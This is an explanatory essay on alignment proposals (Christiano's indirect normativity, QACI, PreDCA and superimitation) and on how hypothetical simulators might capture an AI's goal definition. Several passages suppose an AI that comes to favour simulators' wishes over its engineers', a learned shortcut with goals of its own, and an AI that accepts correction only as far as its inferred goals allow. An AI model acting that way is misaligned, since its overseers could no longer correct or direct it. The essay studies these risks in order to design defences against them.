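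Wyeth also expects the malign hypothesis to lose weight as time passes. The agents would intervene just after moments that are important and easy to describe, and fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so such moments become rarer. Each one that passes without an intervention counts against the hypothesis. But this could take years, and the AI would be most at risk around the most important decisions. Dai thinks the agents could counter this by stopping a simulation after intervening in it and using the computing power to start another from an untouched copy of our world as it is now. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question is relevant to alignment at all.

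### From the ideal prior to trained networks

Present AI systems are neural networks, and their developers do not give them a list of all possible programs weighted by length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* closely connects such networks to Solomonoff's method. But a system can approximate the ideal method's predictions on ordinary text without assigning the same probabilities to hypotheses about other universes. A network does limited calculation for each word it produces, so it can't run a step-by-step simulation of a universe in which life evolves.

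A similar point came up in the discussion of Wyeth's post. One participant preferred to think about a version of Solomonoff's method that caps both the length and the running time of programs, which keeps many of the guarantees. Another replied that such a cap would usually exclude even the true laws of our universe, because running them takes so much computation. The method would instead find a faster program that predicts well, and this might be another learning procedure. If that procedure had goals of its own, it could predict accurately for as long as doing so served those goals. This possibility doesn't require simulators or other universes, and alignment researchers also worry about it in neural networks.

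A capable network could still reason about simulators in words, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. Kosoy believes the danger extends well beyond Solomonoff's method, to any AI that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can work out roughly what kinds of simulators there are. Such an AI might ask why it is the AI rather than someone or something else, and conclude that simulators are the best explanation because they have a reason to be interested in AIs.

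One critic of this view found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument, because there would always be doubt about whether this was a sensible way to reason. Kosoy replied that nobody yet has a developed theory of simulators, and that people might feel differently about one that explained the exact values of physical constants. Such a general doubt would probably stop a person from doing anything drastic. It would restrain an AI with a rescaled pointer less, because the AI would start to favour the simulators' wishes over the engineers' as soon as it thought the simulators were more likely than not to be the ones it serves.

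## Locating a human by recorded data

A designer could try to avoid pointers by leaving the AI out of the definition. The goal would contain a long recording of one person and a mathematical rule for deriving what that person wants from the recording, instead of a phrase like "the people who built me". The recording consists of the same 0s and 1s wherever the AI is and whoever is typing to it, so changing the AI's beliefs about its surroundings wouldn't change whom the definition picks out.

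### Christiano's definition

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) works out such a definition. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

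Suppose the person is Ana Ruiz, one of the engineers. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Researchers scan Ana's brain and store the data as a string of bits.
2. The definition searches all possible programs for the one that best explains the string. This program, H, is supposed to be a model of Ana.
3. The definition connects H to T, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed.
4. The modelled Ana thinks for as long as she likes, with T's help, and finally outputs a number, U.
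5. The AI acts so as to make U as high as possible.

The AI can affect U because Ana can use T to simulate the AI and output a higher number the better the AI behaves. This works like the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

Nobody has to run this calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The AI would have to estimate U, as a mathematician might estimate that number. The post also objects that the researchers would make ethical decisions without noticing. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, but it may also be part of why they sympathise with others. Whoever decides whether the modelled Ana gets hungry may therefore influence her conclusions.

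In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a short summary of the proposal, Christiano defends handing the philosophical work to someone with more time, because people alive today may face a catastrophe before they finish it. In the comments, one reader imagined a person forced to spend the rest of their life in a box answering a moral question, who gave the wrong answer out of spite. The reply was that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by creating a pleasant workplace and some colleagues. Others doubted that one person could organise a whole society of simulated people without that person's values or the society's drifting.

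Another objection is that if Ana's values are partly selfish, the modelled Ana may realise this and have the AI benefit *her* instead of the woman who was scanned. Nobody has captured the definition in this case, because it picks out the intended model. But Ana's colleagues presumably expected the AI to help people outside the calculation.

### One recording and two explanations

The definition depends on its second step, which finds a program to explain the recording. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described several ways this step can go wrong when the "best" program is taken to be the shortest.

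Suppose the recording is a trillion bits long and the shortest program that models only Ana's brain is a billion bits long. A program that calculates the history of our universe and then reads the scanner might be only 800 bits long, the invented figure from the earlier comparison. If the laws of physics are deterministic, Ana's brain and even the random-looking noise in the scanner follow from the starting conditions. The shortest explanation of the recording may therefore be a model of the whole universe, which doesn't single her out.

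This is a problem even without simulators. The definition is supposed to show what Ana does when given new inputs. If H is a whole universe, a new question appears on a screen in an ordinary laboratory, where colleagues come and go and Ana ages. Whoever reaches the keyboard first can answer for her, including an AI that somebody builds in that universe before she finishes thinking.

Now add the simulators from the universal prior, whose program had 780 bits in the same comparison. The two explanations of Ana's recording then compare as follows:

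| Stage | Intended explanation | Captured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output during the scan | Ana's recording | The same recording, bit for bit |
| What produces it | Ana's brain | Simulators who have copied the recording |
| New input | Ana learns that she can use T and should decide what the AI is to aim for | The simulators notice that the input is no longer what Ana saw during the scan |
| What happens next | Ana thinks, perhaps for centuries | The simulators decide what "Ana" will answer |
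| The AI's goal | What Ana concludes | What the simulators want |

The simulators can tell when to start lying by comparing the input with the recording. They copy what Ana did as long as the two match, and a mismatch means that somebody is using the definition. They could then write her answer themselves, or they could simulate her faithfully but control what she sees and whom she talks to, so that she reaches the conclusion they want without noticing anything unusual.

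A longer recording would rule out slightly wrong models of Ana's brain, but not the simulators, who copy it without mistakes.

Christiano also considers that the person being modelled could be the one who interferes. If Ana follows a logical decision theory and realises that someone will use her behaviour in the scanner to define a goal, she may behave differently to influence that goal. A different measure of simplicity or a restriction on the programs might remove one of these hazards, but the post doesn't offer a general solution.

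Removing the AI from the definition therefore changes how simulators can capture it. Under a pointer, they have to change either what the AI believes about its world or who in that world fits the pointer. Under this definition, they have to be part of the shortest explanation of one string. Whether they are is a mathematical fact that nobody can change once the designers have chosen the string, the programming language and the rule. If they are, the AI has the wrong goal from the beginning, and it would keep that goal even if it learned for certain that it was in the laboratory.

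### Whether an AI could work with the definition

The AI's beliefs about its surroundings matter again once it tries to estimate U. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's summary showed how hard that estimate might be. Suppose the designers replace the scan with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the scan that nobody can feasibly reverse, and add an instruction to search all possible scans until one matches. U doesn't change, because the definition still refers to the same scan. People who know where the hash came from can still say that torturing humans probably lowers U, but the AI can't learn this from the definition alone.

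The original definition contains the scan itself, so it should be easier to use, but the AI would still have to turn raw scan data into a usable model of a person. One suggestion was that the AI could borrow the models people have of each other, or ask people directly. The critic wondered what it could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

If the AI looks for clues outside the definition, it has to consider where the recording came from. An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation has some evidence that the shortest explanation of the recording involves simulators. It may then estimate U by working out what the simulators want. The definition still refers to the same thing, so further calculation could in principle correct a wrong estimate, but the AI may have to act long before it could do so.

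By 2021 Christiano was using a different definition. Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a report he wrote with colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, is mainly about getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. It also proposes a version of indirect normativity based on the judgments of people in possible futures that the AI can predict. When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano repeated his basic concern from the earlier discussion. That version defined U precisely, as the output of a program that somebody could run for an extremely long time, but an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned, though less so, that the definition depended on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike real ones.

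The newer approach makes the AI's task easier, because the AI already has to predict people to act. It probably also makes the definition depend more on the AI's beliefs about where it is. An AI that thinks it is in a simulation will look for those people in the simulated future, which the simulators control.

### Leake's question and answer

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher at Orthogonal, tried to keep the goal mathematical without modelling a brain. *An Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), which is to find a piece of data in the world and work out what would have happened if that data had been different.

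With Ana as the person, it goes like this. Before anyone switches on the AI, Ana's computer generates a file of several gigabytes of random data. Leake calls such a file a blob. Ana reads it straight away. If it looks random, as it will, she carries on with her day. If it had contained a question, she would have spent about a week on it and saved her answer in a file with a recognisable signature. The mathematical definition then does the following:

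1. It considers possible starting states of the universe and calculates what follows from each.
2. In the resulting worlds, it looks for the random file, using one program that separates the file from everything else and another that puts the world back together with a different file in its place.
3. It replaces the random file with a request to return a good scoring of actions.
4. It runs the altered world forward until Ana's signed answer appears.
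5. It reads the answer as mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score.

The AI then looks for one action with a high score, carries it out and stops. Leake expects this action to be building a better AI. The request doesn't depend on what the AI does, and Ana's week comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't manipulate her into giving an answer that makes its job easy.

Ana doesn't have to finish in one week. Her answer can be a piece of mathematics that sends a new question, with her notes attached, to another copy of herself in the same week. She can repeat this as often as she likes, and she can send the same question to several copies so that if one has an accident, the others can continue. Like Christiano's modelled person, she may be disturbed to realise that she is part of a calculation. Leake thinks that some people understand the situation well enough to act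 sensibly anyway.

The AI can't calculate the history of the universe any more than it can calculate U. Leake answers that people make reasonable guesses all the time about things they can't calculate. Nobody can simulate the world from the Big Bang to this afternoon, but we can guess whether a friend is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. This helps only if the AI is good at this kind of reasoning, and a commenter on Leake's dialogue suspected that the AI would have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan began to work. Christiano's concern about his own 2012 definition seems to apply here too.

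### How QACI weights possible locations

A great many programs could find the file somewhere, so the definition needs a rule for how much each of them counts. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, give a rule with four main parts:

- **Simplicity.** The two programs that take the world apart and put it back together get more weight if they are simple. If both use the same complicated information, such as how to read a laptop's memory, it counts only once.
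- **Running time.** Programs that take longer to run get less weight.
- **Closeness in time.** For each pair of programs, only the closest matching moment counts.
- **Shared past.** A location gets more weight if the altered world has much the same history as the original one. This favours programs that change the file and leave other things alone.

The rule multiplies these quantities, so a large advantage in one can outweigh a disadvantage in another. Suppose the definition can find the file on Ana's laptop or in a simulated copy of the laboratory, and the programs that find it in the simulation are 20 bits simpler but take a thousand times as long to run. Their simplicity multiplies the simulated copy's weight by about a million, and their running time divides it by a thousand. If the two locations are otherwise equal, the simulated copy gets about a thousand times as much weight as the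 laptop.

Leake and Persson also add two "observation" files to help identify our world. These could contain a copy of Wikipedia, a copy of a language model, the AI's own code, and an explanation of the plan. The engineers produce one before the random file and the other after it, but before the AI's launch. The definition requires the world with the second observation to come after the world with the question, which rules out many places where a matching file appears by chance.

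Once the definition has found the question, it rescales the weights of the possible answers to add up to one. So if Ana did something complicated that made her answer hard to find, the location doesn't lose weight for it. The AI's final scores combine the answers from all the locations, weighted by how well each location fits the rule.

### Copies and forgeries

A random file of several gigabytes will almost certainly not appear twice on Earth by chance. But a simulator who reproduces the laboratory also reproduces the file, the observations, and Ana's habit of signing her answers. The definition can then refer to the question inside the simulation, and the simulator can decide what answer appears a week later.

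Leake also worries about a cruder method, in which aliens generate files at random. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, they would produce Ana's file in some branch of history. If the file has n random bits, this happens in a fraction 2^(−n) of their branches, which is tiny for a file of this size. But if Ana's computer also used quantum randomness, her file exists in the same fraction of her branches. The two fractions cancel, so what matters is how much weight the aliens have compared with Ana's laboratory. The aliens would also have to match the observations, so simulating the laboratory looks like the more practical attack. Leake would like someone who knows more physics to find out whether superintelligences could forge any file the engineers might produce.

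She divides mistaken locations into naive and adversarial ones. A naive mistake picks out something irrelevant, such as a random fluctuation that happens to match the file. In an earlier draft, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, she expected the search to return garbage in most worlds and hoped that the correct cases would still outweigh the noise. This is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, since random scores should roughly cancel. Adversarial mistakes don't cancel, because the party behind them wants particular actions to score highly. If captured locations carry more than half the weight, a simple average can give the attacker's favourite action the highest score, even though the average includes Ana's answer.

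One defence is the signature, a long string that takes a lot of computation to produce. Leake would attach one to each answer so that the definition doesn't pick out some easily found string instead. The people outside the AI must be able to compute the signature when the AI feasibly can't, for example because they have a quantum computer and the AI has only ordinary ones. This makes it harder for the AI to forge answers, but a simulator with enough computing power can simulate the quantum computer along with the rest of the laboratory.

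The rule about closeness in time addresses a different attack. An AI built after Ana's week could fill its part of the universe with signed answers to try to make the definition find one of them instead of hers. If only the nearest match counts, Ana's answer should come first. But Leake and Persson apply this rule separately to each pair of programs. A program that reads Ana's laptop directly will probably not work on a simulator's memory. Reading that memory requires a different program, for which the nearest match may be the simulated answer. The rule therefore protects Ana much better against later forgeries in her own world than against a copy of her world.

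Leake also suggests combining the scores with a bargaining rule called Rose, which another researcher designed to stop parties from gaining by making threats. Someone in the discussion *an argument against indirect normativity* claims that distant blackmailers threaten any AI with a logical decision theory, whether or not its goal is indirect, so such a rule could also be useful for AIs with direct goals. But simulators who hold most of the weight have little need to make threats, and a rule that respects those weights would presumably still favour them.

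Leake and Persson considered having Ana return a utility function over whole worlds instead of a score for each action. The AI might then notice that it has very little influence over the future when it is in a captured simulation, and give more weight to the cases where it isn't in one. This resembles Matolcsi's advice to weigh probabilities by what is at stake. Leake and Persson couldn't see how to make the idea work, or whether it would help much, and kept the simpler scores.

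Some attacks need no simulator. In the altered world, somebody might launch a dangerous AI during the week when Ana is thinking, and that AI could write her answer. Each question she sends to another copy of that week creates another chance for this to happen. Leake lists this risk among the unsolved problems, along with finding better ways to make sure that the files pick out the intended world.

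Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* collects the posts on the proposal, which describe a mathematical goal. Nobody has reported building an AI that pursues it. Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they assume a suitable signature function without constructing one, and Leake isn't confident in the current treatment of physics. The plan also needs an AI that cares only about finding a high-scoring action and can affect the world only through that action. Leake treats this as a separate problem and asks people not to publish ideas about it, because she thinks they could help somebody build a dangerous AI.

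## Finding the AI's makers by counterfactual tests: the PreDCA proposal

QACI finds Ana through a file on her laptop, and a simulator can copy the file along with the laptop. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal from 2022, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), looks for agents who could have stopped the AI from existing. It uses a pointer by origin, with a precise test in place of the word "built". For each environment hypothesis, the procedure is:

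1. Find every agent who could have prevented the AI from existing. These agents are its precursors.
2. Check whether any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
3. If there is one, discard the hypothesis, because it is probably a malign hypothesis with a simulator in it.
4. Otherwise, decide which precursors are human and work out what they want.
5. Combine their wishes and act on them.

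As in Christiano's proposal, these steps only define the goal, and the AI would have to estimate what they imply. To do so, it needs a way to tell which programs are running in a given world, which of them are agents, and what those agents want.

### Describing the world from outside

The method for finding programs comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Most formal models of an ideal agent, including AIXI, use hypotheses that predict the agent's own inputs. As Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, this makes some absurd hypotheses look reasonable. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, the AI might conclude that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. This adds very little to the length of the hypothesis, because "all my pixels are black" is a simple event from the AI's point of view. A physicist would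 dismiss the idea because the laws of physics don't refer to any particular camera or towel.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from outside, as a physicist would. It covers the physical universe, the outputs of all possible programs, and the links between the two. For example, if Ana's laptop is calculating the thousandth digit of pi, the digit on the screen must match the program's output.

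The AI uses such links to work out which programs are running. It tests whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. If a different output would put a different digit on Ana's screen, the world is running the program. If nothing physical would change, the AI has no reason to think the program is running. Kosoy and Appel call the mathematical operation behind this test the bridge transform.

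The AI finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers two things its program might do on seeing one, such as raising a robot's left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, its program must be running somewhere with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room.

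A hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule to say where the AI's camera is, so it doesn't lose weight because the camera is in an ordinary place. In the earlier comparison of two programs, the malign one was 20 bits shorter only because its data were easier to locate. Without the bits for location, both invented programs are 500 bits long, and the odds fall from a million to one in the simulators' favour to even.

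Physicalism also doesn't count copies of an AI. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies, but it is unclear how many run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. In her theory, a world either runs the AI with a certain history of inputs or it doesn't, so a million simulated copies with the same evidence don't make a hypothesis any more probable. This blocks the step in Yudkowsky's argument that relied on counting copies, though a simulator could still gain from living in a simple universe.

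"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles ignorance. Suppose an AI sees a 0 or a 1 each day. It has several hypotheses about the even days, one of them correct, but no good hypothesis about the odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd days, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn the pattern on the even days too. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions for the odd days, and it chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. This is useful for an AI whose world contains people and other machines too complicated to model exactly.

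### Who could have prevented the AI?

Let G be the AI's source code and H some other agent. H is a precursor of G under a hypothesis if H could have followed some policy (a complete plan for what to do in every situation) that would have prevented G from ever running.

This test counts more people as precursors than the earlier one, which asked what would have happened if somebody had been missing. Ana's colleagues could have covered for her absence, but she is a precursor because she could have wiped the servers the night before the launch. A cleaner with a key to the server room is also a precursor, and Ana's great-grandparents are too if the AI wouldn't have existed had they not had children. Kosoy acknowledges that the definition may include any human who ever lived, and perhaps some of our hominid ancestors.

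PreDCA excludes agents whose existence depends on what the AI does. Otherwise, the AI could build a robot that is easy to please and treat it as the person to serve.

A simulator who runs the only instance of G is a precursor, because it could have left its computer off. If the laboratory exists in the same world, the simulator isn't a precursor, because G would run in the laboratory anyway. The engineers can fail the test for the same reason. Suppose a simulator runs the same source code without simulating the engineers. If Ana wiped her servers, G would still run in the simulation, and if the simulator switched off its computer, G would still run in the laboratory, so neither is a precursor. If the simulation includes Ana, she still passes the test, because the test changes the output of her program and therefore what she does everywhere that program is running.

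### Recognising agents and their goals

The universe runs many programs that aren't agents, so Kosoy needs a measure of agency. Let U be a utility function, which gives a score to each possible outcome. Her measure is

g(H|U) = −log Pr[a random policy does at least as well as H's policy, according to U]

With logarithms to base 2, an agent whose results only one random policy in 1,024 would match has a g of 10 bits.

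An agent can have a high g for many utility functions, including the one that rewards it for doing exactly what it did. Kosoy therefore favours simple goals. The probability that H has the goal U is proportional to 2^(g(H|U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U.

An example adapted from Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA, shows how this works. Ana has 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables in front of her, eight of them red, and somebody replaces each one she takes. She takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. With invented lengths for the two descriptions, the possible goals compare as follows:

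| Possible goal | Chance that a random policy does as well | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take red things | 1/16 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Take these four things in this order | 1/65,536 | 16 bits | 20 bits | −4 bits |

The difference is five bits, so the AI thinks it is 32 times as likely that Ana wanted red things. It can use the same subtraction to decide whether something is an agent. A table has a very high g for the goal of being exactly that table, but the goal takes so long to specify that subtracting its length cancels the high g.

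One reader noticed that the result depends on how we choose the random policies. If they pick evenly from the 16 items, each further choice Ana makes adds four bits to the g of "do exactly what this brain would do" but only one bit to the g of "take red things". A description of her brain is very long, but its length is fixed, so after enough choices the AI would conclude that Ana's goal is to behave exactly like Ana. That goal contains no information about how to help her.

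This doesn't happen if simpler policies are more likely to be chosen. A random policy would then match Ana's brain with roughly the probability implied by its description length, so imitating it would add no more to g than to K. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a newer measure, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM), and notes that such contrived goals typically fail under it.

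### Removing hypotheses with simulators in them

The AI classifies each precursor as benign, irrelevant or malign. Humans are benign. Animals and earlier AI models are irrelevant if they existed before the AI in the ordinary, unsimulated account of its history. Simulators are malign, and the AI discards a hypothesis if it contains even one malign precursor. To tell the classes apart, Kosoy suggests using an agent's g, its computing power, a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and what people know about other AI systems.

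Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. In h1, engineers build it in an ordinary laboratory. In h2, engineers do the same inside a universe that a simulator is running.

| | h1: engineers only | h2: engineers and a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precursors | Ana, other humans, an earlier AI model | The same, plus the simulator |
| Classes | Benign and irrelevant | Benign, irrelevant and malign |
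| Decision | Keep | Discard |
| Weight afterwards | 1 | 0 |

The AI then serves the humans in h1. It has no new evidence that h2 is false, but it gives h2 no influence over its goal. Even if it is in the simulation, it acts as though it were in the laboratory, as the laboratory's engineers would want.

The classifier will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose h2 stands for a large family of simulation hypotheses, and the classifier misses the simulator in one in a thousand of them, by weight. If the odds start even, the surviving simulation hypotheses have about 0.1% of the total weight. But if the odds start at a million to one in favour of the simulators, as they were under the universal prior, the survivors still have 99.9%. The classifier would then have to miss fewer than one in a million to give the engineers a majority. The filter therefore depends heavily on physicalism having already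 reduced the odds.

Human simulators could pass the filter even if it works correctly. In Matolcsi's plan to protect us from a rogue AI, humanity's descendants would run simulations of early AI, and these descendants might well count as human. PreDCA would then treat them as benign precursors and include their wishes. A distant AI poses a different problem, because the classifier has to distinguish it from an earlier AI model that merely wrote some of the code.

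Once the AI has removed the malign hypotheses, it combines the utilities of the benign precursors within each remaining hypothesis. Kosoy suggests rescaling the results to make them comparable across hypotheses. Alternatively, the AI could choose what to do by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities.

### Finding the person at the keyboard

Ana may not want the AI to serve every human who could have prevented its creation. To single her out as its user, Kosoy looks for the precursor with the quickest two-way connection to the AI.

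Some effects of the AI's first output reach other agents, whose actions then affect the AI's later inputs. Let t be the time an effect takes to travel from the AI to an agent and back. For Ana, who reads the screen and types a reply, t might be ten seconds. For her manager, who gets a report each evening, it is closer to a day. For a distant agent, t might be very large, or undefined if no effect ever returns. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the smallest t.

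Kosoy checks whether one agent affects another by supposing that the first acts at random and measuring the mutual information between its actions and what the second observes. Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one thing from knowing another. If the AI prints one of eight symbols at random and Ana can see which one, she learns three bits about the AI's action. If her manager sees only whether the symbol was one of the first four, he learns one bit.

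The connection is less complete in the other direction, because the AI's sensors can't pick up every signal in Ana's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value that only the user should meet and choosing the agent with the most mutual information within that time. She thinks the malign class is still needed, because somebody might arrange a simulation in which a malign agent has the closest connection.

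As in QACI, the AI uses the goals its user, Ana, had before it could influence her, so it gains nothing by persuading her to want something easier. But it has to reconstruct her past from surviving evidence, and a reader asked what would happen if somebody destroyed or forged that evidence. Soto replied that tampering leaves traces a sufficiently capable AI would notice. The reader wasn't convinced that enough traces would always survive, and destroying a lot of evidence at once does seem easier than reconstructing it.

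### When the counterfactual has no answer

The first weakness Kosoy lists is that the definition of a precursor may have holes, and she identified one herself. To test whether Ana is a precursor, the AI must suppose that she prevents it from existing. It does this by keeping only the probability distributions in its hypothesis that rule out her building it. But if the hypothesis makes it certain that Ana builds the AI, no such distributions exist and the test has no defined answer. The AI could then fail to detect Ana because it was certain that she had built it, and it could miss a simulator for the same reason.

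Leaving Ana's decision completely open doesn't solve this. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the least favourable case, which could be the one where Ana doesn't build it. Nothing the agent does can make a difference in that case, so the hypothesis has effectively no influence on its plans. Detection works if Ana's decision depends on how she expects the AI to behave; for example, she might build it only if she predicts that it will be helpful. Kosoy finds such dependence plausible.

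Kosoy also suggests that the AI could consider less definite versions of the hypothesis that take few extra bits to describe. One version might specify everything the original does except whether Ana went ahead. The AI could then work out what follows if she refused. Kosoy calls these "soft counterfactuals" and sketches the calculation. She thinks the definition of a precursor needs more mathematical work before anyone can be confident in it.

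She has two other main concerns. The first is that she has no concrete plan for a good enough classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. The second is that once the AI is confident it has identified the right people, it will let them correct it only as far as the goals it has inferred require. If it is wrong about Ana's goals, her objections may not stop it. Better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this danger.

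### Could the AI and its user disagree about where they are?

Kosoy later suggested that the AI might not need to remove malign hypotheses at all. Her reason is a conjecture modelled on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. He proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, they can't disagree. Kosoy's version concerns two agents, such as Ana and the AI, who satisfy these conditions:

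- They are in the same physical universe.
- Each can see what the other sees.
- Neither has a special location in that universe.
- They start with similar or compatible beliefs about which worlds are probable.
- Perhaps they also have similar utility functions.

She conjectures that their beliefs will converge, however complicated it would be to translate one agent's point of view into the other's.

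To apply the argument to simulations, suppose the AI considers a hypothesis in which a simulator is fooling it with a simulation detailed enough to work indefinitely. The AI can see Ana and react to her, so the simulation has to contain a detailed Ana who reacts to the AI. Physicalism gives no extra weight to a world in which the AI's camera is easier to locate than Ana's eyes, so she has to find the hypothesis as plausible as the AI does. If they both come to believe it, Ana is still the person in the simulation with the closest connection to the AI, so the AI still serves her.

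Under the conjecture, Ana and the AI could both conclude that they are simulated without this changing whom the AI serves. But the conjecture would not protect Ana if a simulator could fool the AI with a rough model of her that produces the right words but isn't detailed enough to count as an agent. The AI might then find no user, or identify the simulator as its user. Kosoy suggests that the definition may need to allow for roughly simulated people, unless any sufficiently good rough model turns out to be an agent with similar goals.

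The last condition could make the argument circular. If Ana and the AI agree only when they have similar goals, the conjecture can't explain how the AI acquires Ana's goals. Kosoy hopes a mathematical argument can resolve this circularity, as such an argument does for some programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

### Soto's objections and Kosoy's replies

Soto questioned whether the bridge transform finds the programs that are running. One program might look for a contradiction in a mathematical theory while another looks for a proof that the theory has none, and they can't both succeed. If only the first is running, assuming a different output for the second would still change what we expect to see in the physical world. The AI might then conclude that the second is running too, when the world only contains information about what that program would output.

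Kosoy accepts this when two programs do exactly the same thing. If one is an uploaded human, so is the other. Soto then imagined a program that simulates a room where a person gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and that reports whether the person screams. A simple search for contradictions could give the same final answer, so he asked whether running the search would count as running a person in pain. Kosoy said it wouldn't, because the simulation also runs everything else the person does, while the search determines only the final yes or no. Soto accepted this explanation.

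He was more worried about the number of possible simulators. The AI has to consider an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and some of them will contain simulators that closely resemble humans. A rough classifier could easily miss these. Kosoy answered that, because of the agreement conjecture, she no longer thought the classifier or the model of human cognition was necessary.

Soto then asked whether a simulator could become the user by reacting to the AI faster than Ana does. It could slow the simulation down, watch each output as it appeared, and make tiny changes to the AI's inputs in response. Kosoy had changed the rule to deal with such cases. Under the new rule, anyone whose connection to the AI is close enough counts as a user. The AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user, so it discards this one if both the simulator and Ana count.

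Soto suggested that the simulator might push Ana outside the limit as well, by adding small delays in parts of her brain that the AI can't observe. Kosoy replied that a small delay would still leave her within the limit, and a large one would show up in her exchanges with the AI, which the simulation has to reproduce. Soto accepted that there would be a serious problem only if the simulation of Ana were very rough, the gap Kosoy had already identified.

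Kosoy's reply seems good on timing, but it depends on a limit that includes Ana and nobody else in the true world. If a colleague sits next to Ana and also types to the AI, there may be two users, and the AI would then discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups for later.

Soto also doubted that any training procedure could exclude every simulator, given how many forms an attack could take. Kosoy compared this with cryptography, where researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that a protocol resists all possible attacks without having to list each attack. Soto agreed that variety alone doesn't make a defence impossible. Kosoy is aiming for a proof of this kind but doesn't have one yet.

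Soto also worried that the danger could come from inside the AI. A practical system would use shortcuts to update its hypotheses, and training might produce a shortcut with goals of its own. That shortcut could favour hypotheses that describe Ana slightly wrongly, in just the way needed to change what the AI does. Kosoy replied that the AI she has in mind would use an algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least had good reason to believe, would converge to the correct hypothesis. Another reader complained that PreDCA then assumes a solution to one of the hardest parts of the problem. Soto agreed that the proposal was underwhelming without that solution, though he thought Kosoy might have unpublished reasons for optimism.

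They disagreed more fundamentally about values. Soto feared that an AI that infers people's goals from their behaviour could preserve biases and habits that later generations would regret. Kosoy didn't consider this a meaningful concern, because if people want future generations to be able to reconsider, that wish is already among the goals the AI should infer.

### Goals that can only favour more computation

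Infra-Bayesian physicalism originally had a monotonicity principle, under which an agent could value a computation's running but could never prefer that it not run. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to adopt human goals. Most people would rather nobody ran a computation that amounts to somebody's suffering, but such an AI couldn't share that preference. Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and for some time every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

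In 2025, Marcus Ogren published non-monotonic physicalism, a version of the theory that removes the limitation. According to notes added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there is now a "seemingly satisfactory solution", and it no longer seems necessary to explain how human values could obey the principle. The new version makes it possible to state the goals that PreDCA is supposed to infer, but it doesn't help the AI decide whose goals to infer.

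### From PreDCA to superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces PreDCA with a successor that Kosoy first called physicalist superimitation and later renamed computational superimitation (COSI). (Infra-Bayesian physicalism is also now called "formal computational realism".) A superimitator learns another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals more effectively than the agent does, for example because it has a faster computer.

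For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and looks for the user. If it finds no user or several, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise, it infers the user's utility function, and it then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. COSI has no separate class of malign precursors. Suppose Ana is alone with the AI when it starts. The rule would then give these results:

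| Hypothesis | Users | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| There is no simulator | Ana | Serves Ana |
| A simulator runs the laboratory and only watches | Ana | Serves Ana |
| A simulator also exchanges signals with the AI as quickly as Ana does | Ana and the simulator | Discards the hypothesis |
| A simulator writes Ana's messages without simulating her in detail | The simulator | Serves the simulator |

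In the last case, the simulator captures the AI's definition without breaking the rule. Kosoy responds that such a simulation couldn't keep fooling an AI that observes Ana closely.

A more elaborate version also infers the user's beliefs under each hypothesis and has all these possible users bargain over the AI's policy. If they fail to agree, the AI follows the policy it had already chosen. Kosoy adds the bargaining because the simple version doesn't allow for deals between agents in different worlds. Users in simulated worlds would presumably bargain too, so the result would still depend on which hypotheses survived.

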